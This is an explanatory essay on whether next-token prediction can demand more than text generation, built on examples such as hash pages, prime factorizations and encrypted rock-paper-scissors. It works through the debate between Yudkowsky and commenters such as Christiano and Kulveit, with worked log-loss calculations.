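# Learning from text whose source cannot feasibly be inverted: hashes, factorizations and the limits of next-token prediction

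## Generating a text and predicting it

Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text. During training, a model works through a passage from left to right and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next, which makes it a next-token predictor. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Training on a very large collection of text adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities.

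Many researchers think predicting text is demanding enough to teach a model a great deal about the world, since a model can predict well only if it has somehow captured what produced the text. Some texts complicate this idea. A few lines of code can pick a random password, print its cryptographic hash (a kind of scrambled fingerprint) and then print the password. The code runs in far less than a second, but nobody knows a feasible way to predict the password from the hash. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses such cases to argue that predicting text can take more ability than producing it. Other writers draw quite different conclusions from them.

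### Loss, entropy and excess loss

The standard score for a predictor is its log loss. The loss on each token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the token that came next, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2, three bits for 1/8, and zero for certainty. The log loss of a whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". He gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for every other token. Raschka averages over tokens and uses natural logarithms, a common convention for published figures. One unit on that scale equals about 1.44 bits.

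Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor by giving short codes to texts to which the predictor assigns high probability. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, put the overhead at no more than two bits for a complete text, so a model's log loss, measured in bits, is very nearly the length of the file it could compress the text into. Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, describe current language-model training as training for maximum compression.

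How low can the loss go? Take a source that prints A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, each letter independent of the ones before. A predictor that gives exactly these probabilities pays 0.74 bits for an A and 1.32 bits for a B, which averages 0.97 bits per letter. No predictor can do better on average, however much computation it has. That floor is the entropy of the source. A predictor that gives each letter 0.5 pays exactly 1 bit, or 0.03 too many. One that gives A a probability of 0.9 pays only 0.15 bits for each A but 3.32 for each B, which averages 1.42, or 0.45 too many. The surplus is the excess loss, and for any source and any predictor, on average,

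log loss = entropy + excess loss.

The excess loss is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the source to the model. It is the average, over texts from the source, of log₂(P/Q), where P is the source's probability for the text and Q is the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model matches the source exactly. The predictor that gives each letter 0.5 has an excess loss of 0.029 bits per letter, which adds up to about 29 bits over a thousand letters.

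Nobody knows the floor for real text, so one can measure a model's loss on a test set but not split it into entropy and excess. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post that argues for using loss as a shared yardstick. The post lists an "unknown floor" among the difficulties, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Changes in loss are easier to interpret, because the entropy of a fixed source is constant and any fall in loss is therefore a fall in excess loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at 13 OpenAI models tested on the same held-out code and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026,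 and by about 0.156 a year since then. The newer models are therefore approaching the floor for that code much faster, wherever it is.

### The claim that prediction forces discovery

The claim in question is that lowering the loss forces a model to represent the process that produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, defended a version of it in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had suggested that a system trained to predict what people write could at best match people. Sutskever disagreed because, he said, predicting the next token well enough means understanding the underlying reality that led to it. Pachocki takes a related position in the 2026 post, arguing that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and that other methods harness the intelligence already there.

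The argument relies on compression. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026), a survey of the theory, explains that a pattern which permits prediction also makes some outcomes more likely than others, and that an outcome of probability p needs only about log₂(1/p) bits. A text without any pattern cannot be compressed, so a model that compresses a text must be exploiting some regularity, and it must find more of them to compress the text further. The simple ones, such as common words and spelling, run out early. The rest depend on grammar, facts, the plot of the story or the logic of the program, and eventually on whatever produced the text. A model trained to keep lowering its loss should therefore end up with something like a copy of the source's workings.

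*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) makes part of this argument precise with a theorem about tests for telling a model's output from real text by looking at k tokens at a time. If a test flags the model's continuations more often than the real ones by a margin α, called its advantage, then reweighting the model's probabilities to make flagged continuations rarer cuts the model's excess loss on a text of n tokens by at least about α²n/4k bits (the exact constant depends on the logarithm used). Suppose models of increasing size are trained until a slightly larger one brings almost no improvement. No small test can then have much of an advantage, because if one did, the larger model could include the test and have a lower loss. The proof covers recurrent neural networks, which carry a working memory from token to token, and assumes that training reaches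 the lowest loss available at each size.

The claim also has practical support. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training, and Raschka notes that it still tracks perceived real-world performance well. We would expect this correlation if the claim were true of most ordinary text. It is weaker evidence that the claim is true of every text, because the argument for that relies on an unstated assumption that a model can feasibly use any regularity that exists.

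### Why every source has a perfect predictor on paper

A generator, meaning whatever procedure produced the text, need not work from left to right. It can choose some hidden inputs first, compute with them for a while, and print the results in any order. A next-token predictor has to take the tokens as they come. In one sense this costs nothing. The chain rule of probability splits any distribution over texts into next-token probabilities. For a text of three tokens,

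P(x₁x₂x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁x₂),

where the bar means "given". The rule cannot fail, because each conditional probability is by definition a ratio: P(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that a text begins with x₁x₂, divided by the probability that it begins with x₁. Multiply the ratios together and everything cancels except the probability of the whole text. Every source therefore has a perfect next-token predictor, with zero excess loss, as a mathematical object.

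The chain rule does not determine how hard the next-token probabilities are to compute, as Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*. The direct way to find the probability that a text begins with a given prefix is to add up the probabilities of all its completions. If a hundred digits are still to come, there are 10¹⁰⁰ completions. Often a shortcut exists. For the source of As and Bs above, the next-token probabilities are always 0.6 and 0.4. For other sources, the predictor has to work backwards from the tokens so far to the hidden inputs that could have produced them, and there may be no shortcut for doing so.

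### A page of prime factors

A generator writes pages that read "The prime factors of N are p and q." It picks two different two-digit primes at random, multiplies them, and prints the sentence with the smaller prime first. If it picks 67 and 83, it needs four single-digit multiplications and some additions to get N = 5561.

The predictor receives 5561 first and has to give probabilities for the first digit of p from that number alone. It can try dividing by 11, 13, 17 and so on up the list of primes, and the fifteenth attempt succeeds because 5561 is 67 times 83. Once it has p, a single division gives q, so nearly all the computation goes into predicting the digits of p. If the page had printed the factors before N, the predictor would only have had to multiply.

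There are 21 two-digit primes and so 210 possible pairs, all equally likely, which makes the entropy of a page log₂ 210, or 7.71 bits. All of that entropy is in N. Because N determines the factors, an ideal predictor has no loss on them. A predictor that cannot divide, and assigns equal probability to all 210 pairs, adds another 7.71 bits of loss, all of it excess. A predictor that uses only the last digit of N falls between the two. Since 5561 ends in 1, its two primes must both end in 1, both end in 9, or end in 3 and 7. Only 50 pairs qualify, so this predictor's loss on the factors is 5.64 bits.

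A predictor that incurs the full excess loss may still have a perfect description of how the page was generated. Someone who has read the generator's code knows that it picks two primes and multiplies them, and can write more such pages, but does not know the factors of 5561 from this. Achieving low loss on this page also requires running the process in reverse, which the generator never had to do.

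With two-digit primes, the extra ability takes little computation. The table compares the computation needed for generation and prediction as the primes get longer. It assumes that the generator uses schoolbook multiplication and the predictor uses trial division, at a billion divisions per second.

| Digits in each prime | Single-digit multiplications to compute N | Possible divisors to try, at most | Time for the divisions |
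|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10² | under a microsecond |
| 10 | 100 | 10¹⁰ | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 400 | 10²⁰ | about 3,200 years |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 3 × 10⁸³ years |

Doubling the number of digits quadruples the generator's work but squares the number of divisors to try. Testing only odd numbers, or only primes, shortens the list without changing this pattern. Faster methods than trial division exist, but no published method factors numbers on an ordinary computer in time bounded by a polynomial in the number of digits. Such a bound is the usual definition of "efficient" in this field, and multiplication easily meets it.

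Cao and Vempala turn the example into a short proof. Their prompt uses the number 49990139543, which trial division can factor in fewer than 224,000 steps, so the result concerns what happens as the numbers grow. They assume that no efficient algorithm can factor the product of two large random primes more than 1% of the time. An efficient generator can still produce the pages exactly, but an efficient next-token model cannot, because anyone could prompt it with "The prime factors of N are" and read off the factorization. For long enough numbers, the model's output distribution is at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the true one, where 1 means no overlap. Arnon and colleagues credit the underlying observation to a 2023 work by Wu.

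This is consistent with the same authors' theorem about tests, which guarantees a low-loss model that passes small tests, even though a small test can catch wrong factors by multiplying p by q and comparing the result with N. The theorem keeps the model's size modest, but the running time it allows grows faster than exponentially with k, the number of tokens the test inspects, which leaves ample time for brute-force search.

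### One-way functions, hashes and pseudorandom generators

A one-way function is efficient to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it on more than a negligible share of random inputs. A negligible share is smaller than one over any polynomial in the input's length, once the inputs are long enough. Multiplying two large random primes, which factoring reverses, is a leading candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though modern cryptography depends on them. Any one-way function yields a page that is hard to predict if the output is printed before the input.

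A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Its designers aim to make it infeasible to recover an input from its hash, or to find two inputs with the same hash. A single hash function has a fixed output length, so it does not strictly fit a definition about growth, but it serves the same purpose. Suppose a page prints the SHA-256 hash of 128 random bits and then the bits themselves. There are vastly more possible hashes than 128-bit inputs, so the hash almost certainly identifies one input, and the bits that follow have almost no entropy left. The generator evaluated the function once. The predictor's best known approach is to try inputs until one matches the hash, which takes about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average. Without that search, its loss on the random bits is roughly 128 bits, even though the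 hash almost certainly determines them. This difficulty depends on the input being random, because a dictionary search would find a common English word almost at once.

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. A million bits generated from a 128-bit seed have at most 128 bits of entropy, but an efficient predictor does about as well on them as on coin flips, with a total log loss close to a million bits. The text need not contain the seed. Cryptographers have shown that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

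### Three separate questions

Arguments about such pages tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether an efficient predictor with low excess loss exists at all. The answer depends on the source and on what algorithms can do, not on training. The limits that Arnon and colleagues prove apply even to a predictor that someone designs by hand with full knowledge of the source.

Training may not find a good predictor even if one exists. Suppose many pages each print an encrypted message and then the message itself, all under the same secret key. A model with the key in its parameters could predict every message with little computation, but training on the pages might never find the key. Goldberg and colleagues make a similar distinction for compression, between whether a short description exists and whether an algorithm can find it efficiently.

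When a model can't learn the full rule, either because no efficient predictor exists or because training misses it, its loss still pushes it to learn whatever else improves its predictions. On the page about 5561, that includes the wording of the sentence and the fact that the smaller prime comes first. It may also include the rule about last digits, which removes about two of the 7.71 excess bits without finding either factor.

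## The view that prediction can demand more than generation

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting human text can demand more intelligence than its smartest writer had. He asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. He was responding to the worry, which Patel raised with Sutskever, that a model trained on human writing will level off at human ability because imitating people takes no abilities that people lack. In the forum discussion of the post, he says that its one target was the idea that imitating text cannot make a model smarter than the text.

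### Yudkowsky's examples

The first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes, much like the page about 5561. Yudkowsky concedes that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, will not predict such lines when the primes are large. He uses the list only to show that a predictor can need more intelligence than the generator. He then claims more broadly that "in general" it takes more intelligence to predict a particular text than to generate a realistic one. He illustrates the same point with pairs of a hash and the text that was hashed.

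Some ordinary text may also be harder to predict than to write. A news story reports what happened on a certain day, and the results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found. The writers could wait for these outcomes, but a predictor has to infer them from the preceding text, and perhaps no human would be smart enough to do that.

Here Yudkowsky paraphrases Sutskever as saying that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. Sutskever had said something very similar about three weeks earlier to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. In the transcript, Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he says that a network which compresses text really well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", and he calls text "a projection of the world". His example is a detective novel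 in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. Sutskever argues that the better a reader can predict that name, the better the reader has understood the book.

Mistakes can also be harder to predict than to make. A pupil might write 7 × 8 = 54 through a simple slip, but to give "54" a sensible probability, a predictor needs to have worked out that the answer should be 56 and how this pupil tends to go wrong. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a character's errors without being as error-prone as the character. Polished writing adds another difficulty, because a person can spend an hour on a rap verse, while GPT-4 has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps, which Yudkowsky puts loosely at 200.

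In the last example, someone asks you to make up random words and you say, "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has read your entire social media history, hears the first three words and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. He argues that such a mind could act the part of you very well and still be far smarter than you, since you only had to say the word. He does not suggest that any GPT was at this level. A probability of 20% gives a loss of 2.3 bits, against 19.9 bits for a predictor that considers a million made-up words equally likely. Whether any mind could do this reliably depends on how much entropy the word has, given everything you have written. If "mongo" came from some chance event in your brain that left no trace in the text, more intelligence would not help predict it.

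Yudkowsky concludes that GPT's task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if a system trained on it ended up thinking the way humans do. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Kulveit disputed this in the comments on his post, though both agreed that the task does not cap a model at human ability. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being human is not enough to do GPT's task. Even without his stronger conclusion, there is no cap as long as a better-than-human predictor would have a lower loss on some text, as it would on the results sections of scientific papers.

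### Related claims by janus and Shlomi

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus for the AI safety company Conjecture, had already argued that a system able to predict everything all the time is more formidable than anyone it predicts. According to janus, what a model can learn from a dataset is limited by everything the data jointly imply about how the world works, not by the most capable performance in the data, though extracting this knowledge may not be trivial. This argument would hold even if each prediction were easy, because no one author has to anticipate chemists, lawyers and weather reports all at once. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested that a model might also get past the cap by learning how people's characteristics shape what they do and extrapolating to a person with far greater mental ability than anyone alive.

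Tom Shlomi, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, attributed the extra difficulty of prediction to the order in which texts present causes and effects. If a text always gave causes before effects, Shlomi argued, a predictor of it would be no better than the process that produced it. But texts often give the outcome first. Shlomi imagined training data that list the outputs of logic circuits before their inputs. A good enough predictor of such data would be an "NP-oracle", a device that immediately solves any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. He thought GPT-9 would almost certainly not be one, but he attributed this to the limits of training and architecture, not to the loss function.

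A tiny circuit shows how much a perfect predictor would have to compute. Suppose the circuit outputs 1 if at least one of its two random input bits is 1. Once the output 1 appears in the text, three equally likely inputs remain: 01, 10 and 11. A perfect predictor gives the first bit a probability of 2/3 of being 1 and, if it is 1, gives the second bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1. Multiplying the two gives 1/3, the probability of the input 11, so we can work out from the predictor's probabilities that exactly three inputs fit. For a circuit with hundreds of inputs, computer scientists believe that counting the inputs that fit is harder than finding one, so a perfect predictor would be even more powerful than Shlomi's oracle. But if most circuits in the data are easy to work backwards, a predictor can achieve a low average loss and still fail on the hard ones.

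Shlomi's other example is less convincing. He suggested that a good enough predictor, trained on chess records that name the winner before the moves, would play at a superhuman level when prompted with a win for its side. Suppose that in some position human players find a brilliant move 10% of the time and then win 60% of their games, and that they win 50% after any other move. Among the games they won, the brilliant move appears in 0.06/0.51, or about 12%. A perfect predictor would therefore play another move 88% of the time. It might need superhuman judgement to get these percentages right, but its play would stay close to human play.

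### Is prediction harder in general?

Yudkowsky's narrower claim, that some texts are harder to predict than to generate, is true if one-way functions exist. Mazor and colleagues prove that, under the same assumption, some sources can be sampled efficiently, but every efficient next-token predictor has an excess loss on them at least proportional to the length of the text.

Prediction can be as easy as generation, so the broader claim is too strong if "in general" means "always". For the source of independent As and Bs, the generator tosses a weighted coin, and the predictor gives the same two probabilities every time. Any next-token predictor can also generate text by repeatedly drawing a token from its probabilities and adding it to the text. An efficient predictor with no excess loss therefore provides an efficient generator of the same text, so prediction is never much easier than generation.

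Text sampled from a language model is a more realistic case. Its perfect predictor is the same model, doing the same computation for each token as it did when writing. If the model wrote under instructions that aren't in the text, the predictor also has to infer those instructions. Human writers nearly always have hidden inputs of this kind, such as what they saw, planned and deleted. The claim that prediction "in general" demands more than generation is therefore reasonable for human writing, although it does not hold for every source of text.

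The word "predict" can also mislead. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* noted that a simulated coin only has to land heads half the time, which is easier than predicting how a real coin will land. That is true, but a predictor scored by log loss only has to assign heads a probability of 50%, unless the text so far contains a clue about the coin.

### The comparison with GANs

Yudkowsky also says that GPTs have a much harder task than generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a sampler, a neural network that produces samples, and a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell them from real ones. The sampler is trained to fool the discriminator. Even if the discriminator can compute hashes, the sampler can fool it by choosing a text, hashing it, and printing the hash before the text.

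Log loss can rank models in the opposite order. Take pages that print the SHA-256 hash of 128 random bits and then the bits, and compare two models:

- Model A treats all hashes as equally likely, and then all strings of 128 bits. Its loss on a real page is 256 + 128 = 384 bits. The pages it writes are practically always wrong, because the bits have nothing to do with the hash.
- Model B has memorised a million valid pages and gives each a probability of one in a million. Every page it writes is valid. Its loss on almost any real page is infinite, because it gave that page a probability of zero.

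Mixing the two half and half does not help. The chance that a real page is among B's million is about 1 in 3 × 10³², so the mixture nearly always has a loss of 385 bits, one more than A alone. Training on log loss therefore favours A, while a discriminator that checks hashes one page at a time favours B. A commenter in the same forum discussion made the general point that training on log loss selects against picking the text first, even though doing so produces better-looking pages.

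The trick works only because the sampler chooses the whole page. Christiano pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that a conditional GAN, which has to complete a given text so that it looks human, has a harder task than a next-token predictor. If somebody else has chosen the hash, the sampler has to find a text that matches it, or the discriminator will reject the page. A next-token predictor can instead spread its probability over many possible texts. Yudkowsky's comparison therefore holds only for GANs that generate the whole page themselves.

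The same freedom lets a GAN avoid whatever it does badly. In Conjecture's essay, janus mentions a GAN that drew anime characters with their hands always out of sight, because hands are hard to draw. A next-token predictor cannot avoid the hard parts of its training text in this way.

### Search or understanding

In principle, predicting a hash page takes almost no understanding. Trying every input would work, given enough time, and requires no information about the author or the world. A mathematical discovery might shorten the search, as discoveries have for factoring, but it would be an insight into one function and would not help much with other text. The hash example therefore shows that prediction can take more computation than generation, but it is much weaker evidence that prediction takes more intelligence.

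Understanding matters more when the hidden text is ordinary language. If the context narrows the text down to a million equally likely sentences, a predictor needs about half a million attempts on average to find the right one, but a predictor that understands the author can start from a shorter list. Understanding the author doesn't help with random bits, and partial progress reduces the loss very little. A predictor that has eliminated 99% of the possible 128-bit inputs still has a loss of about 121 bits, down from 128.

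Unlike with hashes, each improvement in understanding can lower the loss on scientific results a little. Suppose a paper is about to report a melting point, and a layperson considers 100 values equally likely. A chemist who can narrow them down to 10 lowers the loss by 3.3 bits, and a better theory lowers it further. Some of the remaining loss may be entropy, as with news, where the earlier text may contain no hint of an accident that happened overnight. These examples are better evidence than hashes that prediction rewards understanding beyond the human level, but worse evidence that prediction takes more computation than generation. The process that generated a melting point includes the molecules and the laboratory as well as the author who typed the number.

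Errors also differ from hashes. A predictor can anticipate the pupil's wrong answer of 54 from how people learn multiplication, and a typing slip is mostly random.

Sutskever's detective novel is the closest to a hash page in form. The author can choose the culprit first, work out the clues from that, and print the clues before the name, so the reader has to reason backwards. But the author also designs the clues so that a careful reader can identify the culprit. With a dozen suspects, the reader has very little to search through, and the main task is judging which suspect fits the clues.

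## The view that a hard optimum says little about what training yields

Yudkowsky's examples concern what a perfect or nearly perfect predictor would have to do. Within a day of Yudkowsky's post in April 2023, Christiano and Kulveit had both replied that this reveals little about the models training produces, which are nowhere near perfect. Neither doubted that perfect prediction is extraordinarily hard.

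### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

Christiano wrote that a predictor can keep improving more or less indefinitely and that GPT was far from the limit, so talking about the task's difficulty meant little. When another commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why, he gave the example of playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who shows you each move in advance, encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

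A player who can break the cipher wins every round. A player who can't break it might as well ignore the message. If the opponent chooses at random, any reply wins one round in three, draws one in three and loses one in three, exactly as it would with no message at all. In terms of log loss, the second player pays log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, to predict each move, and the first pays nothing. (The encryption has to mix in some random padding. Without it, a player could encrypt "rock", "paper" and "scissors" with the opponent's public key and see which result matched.)

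Christiano said this game is in one sense much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years, because perfect play requires breaking the encryption. But the game is easier than proving the theorem in the sense that matters, because if a trained player wins 33% of its rounds, the difficulty of perfect play is irrelevant to what it has learned.

The score a player reaches is much more informative. Suppose one message in ten uses a key short enough to factor. A player who can factor the short keys wins all of those rounds and a third of the rest, or 40% overall, so a win rate of 40% over many rounds would be good evidence of some ability to factor. That perfect play wins 100% is no evidence either way about the player's ability. Christiano made similar comparisons for GPT-4. He thought reaching GPT-4's loss on its own task was probably much easier than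 doing the human task at a human level. He added that if one compares perfect scores, nearly perfect genetic fitness is probably harder to achieve than nearly perfect log loss.

The game is an extreme case, because a player gains nothing until the cipher breaks. With most text, a slightly better grasp of the subject lowers the loss slightly, so a model can be far from the limit and still improve steadily. The game supports Christiano's point that the limit is a poor measure of a model's present ability, but it gives no reason to expect the model to stop improving. Christiano expected GPT to become much smarter than a human in the limit.

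### Why a limited predictor would neglect the hash pages

Kulveit's main objection, in his reply to Yudkowsky, is that neither people nor GPTs have unlimited computation for prediction. He wrote that both face a problem of "cognitive economy", which is how to divide limited computation to reduce prediction error the most.

Suppose, for illustration, that one page in a million contains a hash followed by the 128 random bits it was computed from. A model that could invert every hash would reduce its total loss by 128 bits per million pages. A model that improved on ordinary text by a hundredth of a bit per token, at a thousand tokens a page, would reduce its loss by ten million bits over the same pages, about 78,000 times as much. So even if inverting hashes were feasible, a model would usually have a lower loss if it used the capacity this requires for something else.

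Kulveit applied this to several of Yudkowsky's examples. Giving "mongo" a probability of 20% would take so much data and computation that he placed a mind capable of it among "weird and incomprehensible Gods", well beyond superintelligence. A merely very smart mind would probably make little effort to model a string that the text had introduced as random. He divided human errors into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the process that causes it. If a pupil writes 7 × 8 = 54 because he confuses it with 6 × 9, a predictor can reproduce the confusion without working out that the right answer is 56. Predicting a random error is more like predicting lottery numbers, and Kulveit noted that the impossibility of that task reveals little about the people who attempt it.

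Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared training to evolution among pattern recognizers inside the model. On this account, a recognizer for very hard sequences makes so little progress that training puts its parts to other uses, because there is "a sea of easier sequences" to learn. If a hard sequence appears more than once in the training text, the model may memorise it. The commenter presented this as an analogy that would need checking against real models.

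The economic language can mislead, because training makes many small adjustments, each slightly lowering the loss on the text at hand, rather than weighing costs and benefits. Models don't learn to handle hashes because no small adjustment helps with them. For a pattern that a model can learn gradually, the outcome depends on how often it appears and how much capacity it takes. If most of the training text consisted of pages like the one about 5561, learning to divide would be a good use of capacity. Kulveit's argument is therefore convincing for rare patterns that take a lot of capacity, but much less so for patterns that are common or that developers deliberately add to the data.

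### Brains as predictors

Yudkowsky had called it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being a human. Kulveit replied that human brains also work partly to reduce errors in predicting what the senses will report, and that this task has no upper limit either. He gave the example of a friend who had helped analyse the particle collisions behind the discovery of the Higgs boson. To do such work, a human brain needs a predictive model of what enormous numbers of collisions will look like after detectors and computers have processed them.

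Scott Alexander compares language models with brains in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. Alexander calls this a very close, though not exact, analogue of next-token prediction. He is arguing against people who dismiss language models as mere predictors, but his argument also bears on Yudkowsky's. A child may learn addition partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Years later, the same person can do a sum by carrying the one, without thinking about prediction. A training task can therefore explain why a skill exists without describing the thinking involved in using it.

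Alexander's example from AI is how Anthropic's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Researchers at Anthropic found that the model represents quantities such as the position in the line as points on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the helix. Nobody could have worked this out from the loss function, which measures only how good the model's probabilities are. The finding fits Kulveit's view that the differences between people and GPTs come from their inputs, architecture and limits, and that these could lead a model to think either much as people do or very differently.

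Kulveit also called the comparison between "the GPT task" and "being a human" a type error, since the first is a task and the second is a system that does many tasks at a certain level. Comparing them requires choosing a human task and specifying how well each side does. He suggested predicting the activity of the light receptors in the retina as the human task.

| Predicting the retina | Predicting internet text | Which is harder, according to Kulveit |
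|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | Perfectly | Equally hard |
| Well enough to live as a typical human | Almost perfectly | The text, but the comparison isn't very informative |
| Well enough to live as a typical human, along with similar tasks | As well as GPT-4 | Hard to say, because each system would fail at the other's task |

Failing at something another system can do proves little. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which no ordinary person can memorise. Kulveit thought GPT-4 was superhuman in breadth, because it models the writing of all humanity, but worse than people at learning a pattern from few examples.

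In the thread under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter objected that nobody performs brain surgery on people when they predict wrongly, whereas training changes a GPT after each failure. Kulveit answered that brains change after errors too. He then offered the commenter a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved efficiently. He doubted that the hard task and the high reward had made anyone smarter. The response was that sitting in a quiet room for five minutes had been quite easy to predict.

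That response is right that people can make their own sensory input more predictable by closing their eyes, while a model in training can't choose its text. Kulveit's challenge also leaves out most of what makes training work. One failed attempt at a proof teaches very little, but a model receives a score on every token of an enormous collection of text, and partial progress improves the score. Kulveit was still right that difficulty alone doesn't produce ability. He found AI frightening because models, unlike human brains, multiply in size every few months.

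### Printing a hash before its text

Hash pages are a clear case of training that stops far short of the optimum. A commenter on Yudkowsky's LessWrong post described how a model could write such pages without inverting anything. It would silently sample a set of phrases and hash them all. It would then print the first character of one of the hashes, drop every phrase whose hash began differently, and continue until it had printed a whole hash and could print the matching phrase. The commenter argued that training on log loss would steer the model away from this method, towards printing a meaningless string of hash characters followed by unrelated text. This was a warning against one reading of janus's essay, in which a model's output is a sample from some coherent simulated source, because such a model ought to use the method.

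This is because a model in training doesn't choose the hash. A SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 characters, each with 16 possible values. Suppose the model has privately drawn a phrase, gives the first character of its hash a probability of 90%, and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other 15 characters. The real hash begins with the favoured character only one time in 16, so the model's average loss on that character is 6.8 bits. A model that treats all 16 as equally likely has a loss of 4 bits. The private draw increases the loss even if the pages the model generates would be statistically indistinguishable from real ones, because the loss depends on the probabilities the model gives after its draw, and the draw is unrelated to the real page.

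Another commenter replied that hashing candidate phrases should still help in principle, since any increase in the probability of the right hash lowers the loss. The first commenter agreed that the argument applies only to high-entropy text, but said that the benefit for such text is far too small for training to favour hashing candidates.

A short calculation supports both. Suppose the text is equally likely to be any of M phrases, and the model can hash K of them. Its best strategy is to put a share K/M of its probability on the K complete pages it knows, and the rest on random hash characters followed by one of the other phrases. This saves all 256 bits of loss on the hash when the real phrase is among the K, and adds no loss otherwise compared with ignoring the hashes, so the average saving is 256 × K/M bits a page. The share of valid pages among those the model writes itself is also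 K/M, apart from a negligible number of lucky guesses. The results for K = 1,000,000 are as follows.

| Possible phrases | Average saving per page | Valid pages when the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 256 bits | All |
| 1 billion | 0.26 bits | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2¹²⁸ (128 random bits) | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ bits | about 1 in 3 × 10³² |

A million hashes is a generous allowance, since the model would have to compute or remember all of them. Training could plausibly reward knowing the hashes of a short list of common passwords, but for random text the reduction in loss is too small to make a detectable difference in any training run. Even a model that could compute hashes perfectly would almost always print meaningless ones on these pages, so its output would be poor evidence of whether it could hash.

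### Copying human steps

Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it. The loss function doesn't determine which. Given the product 67 × 83, a model might work out 5561 internally because those are the next tokens. Or it might copy a human method and predict the steps a pupil would write: 67 × 80 = 5360, then 67 × 3 = 201, then the total, 5561. Each step is fairly easy to predict from the ones before it, and the answer is right for the same reason the pupil's would be.

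In his comment on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano suggested comparing a model's direct prediction of how a news story will turn out with its prediction of a person thinking step by step about the outcome. If the second gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take. He thought direct prediction benefits from a model's tacit knowledge of news stories, which people lack, but that imitating human steps is more useful for most economically important tasks.

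Writing out steps also gives the model more computation before it answers, which would help even a model whose own steps are quite unlike a human's. Better forecasts from the second request are therefore not clear proof of copying. Kulveit thought it unclear how far GPT-4 had discovered clever methods because they help to predict people, and how far it had picked them up from text that already reflects them, though he expected a mixture.

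All of Yudkowsky's main examples involve thinking that a model does to predict text. If most of a model's ability came from copying, it would be best at problems for which people have written down their reasoning. Hash pages would add almost nothing to that ability, since nobody has written down a feasible way to invert SHA-256.

### Where the two sides still disagree

In his reply to Kulveit, Yudkowsky narrowed his claim to say only that GPTs are not capped at human ability. He said he had not meant that GPT's task would be harder than the tasks humans evolved to solve if both were done perfectly, and he agreed that this would be false. Kulveit agreed that there is no such cap, but still thought that parts of the post's reasoning did not support that conclusion. He preferred to argue that the whole universe generates the text a GPT receives, just as it generates what people see and hear,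 so the complexity of the task limits neither GPTs nor people.

The narrower claim gives less support to Yudkowsky's other conclusion, that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do. A commenter on his post asked how to understand that conclusion once he had retreated to the narrower claim. If "harder" means only that a human couldn't do the task, a model might do it by thinking in largely human ways, with more knowledge and a better memory.

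A later commenter in the LessWrong review of the post defended Yudkowsky by distinguishing the slope of the loss from its lowest point. The commenter agreed with Kulveit that the lowest point reveals little about what a particular system will achieve, but said the post's argument required only that better inference would still lower the loss for a predictor at human level. This defence works well for the examples from science and news but badly for hashes, where the slope is almost zero. A predictor that tried a trillion inputs for every hash of 128 random bits would lower its loss by less than 10⁻²⁴ bits a page on average.

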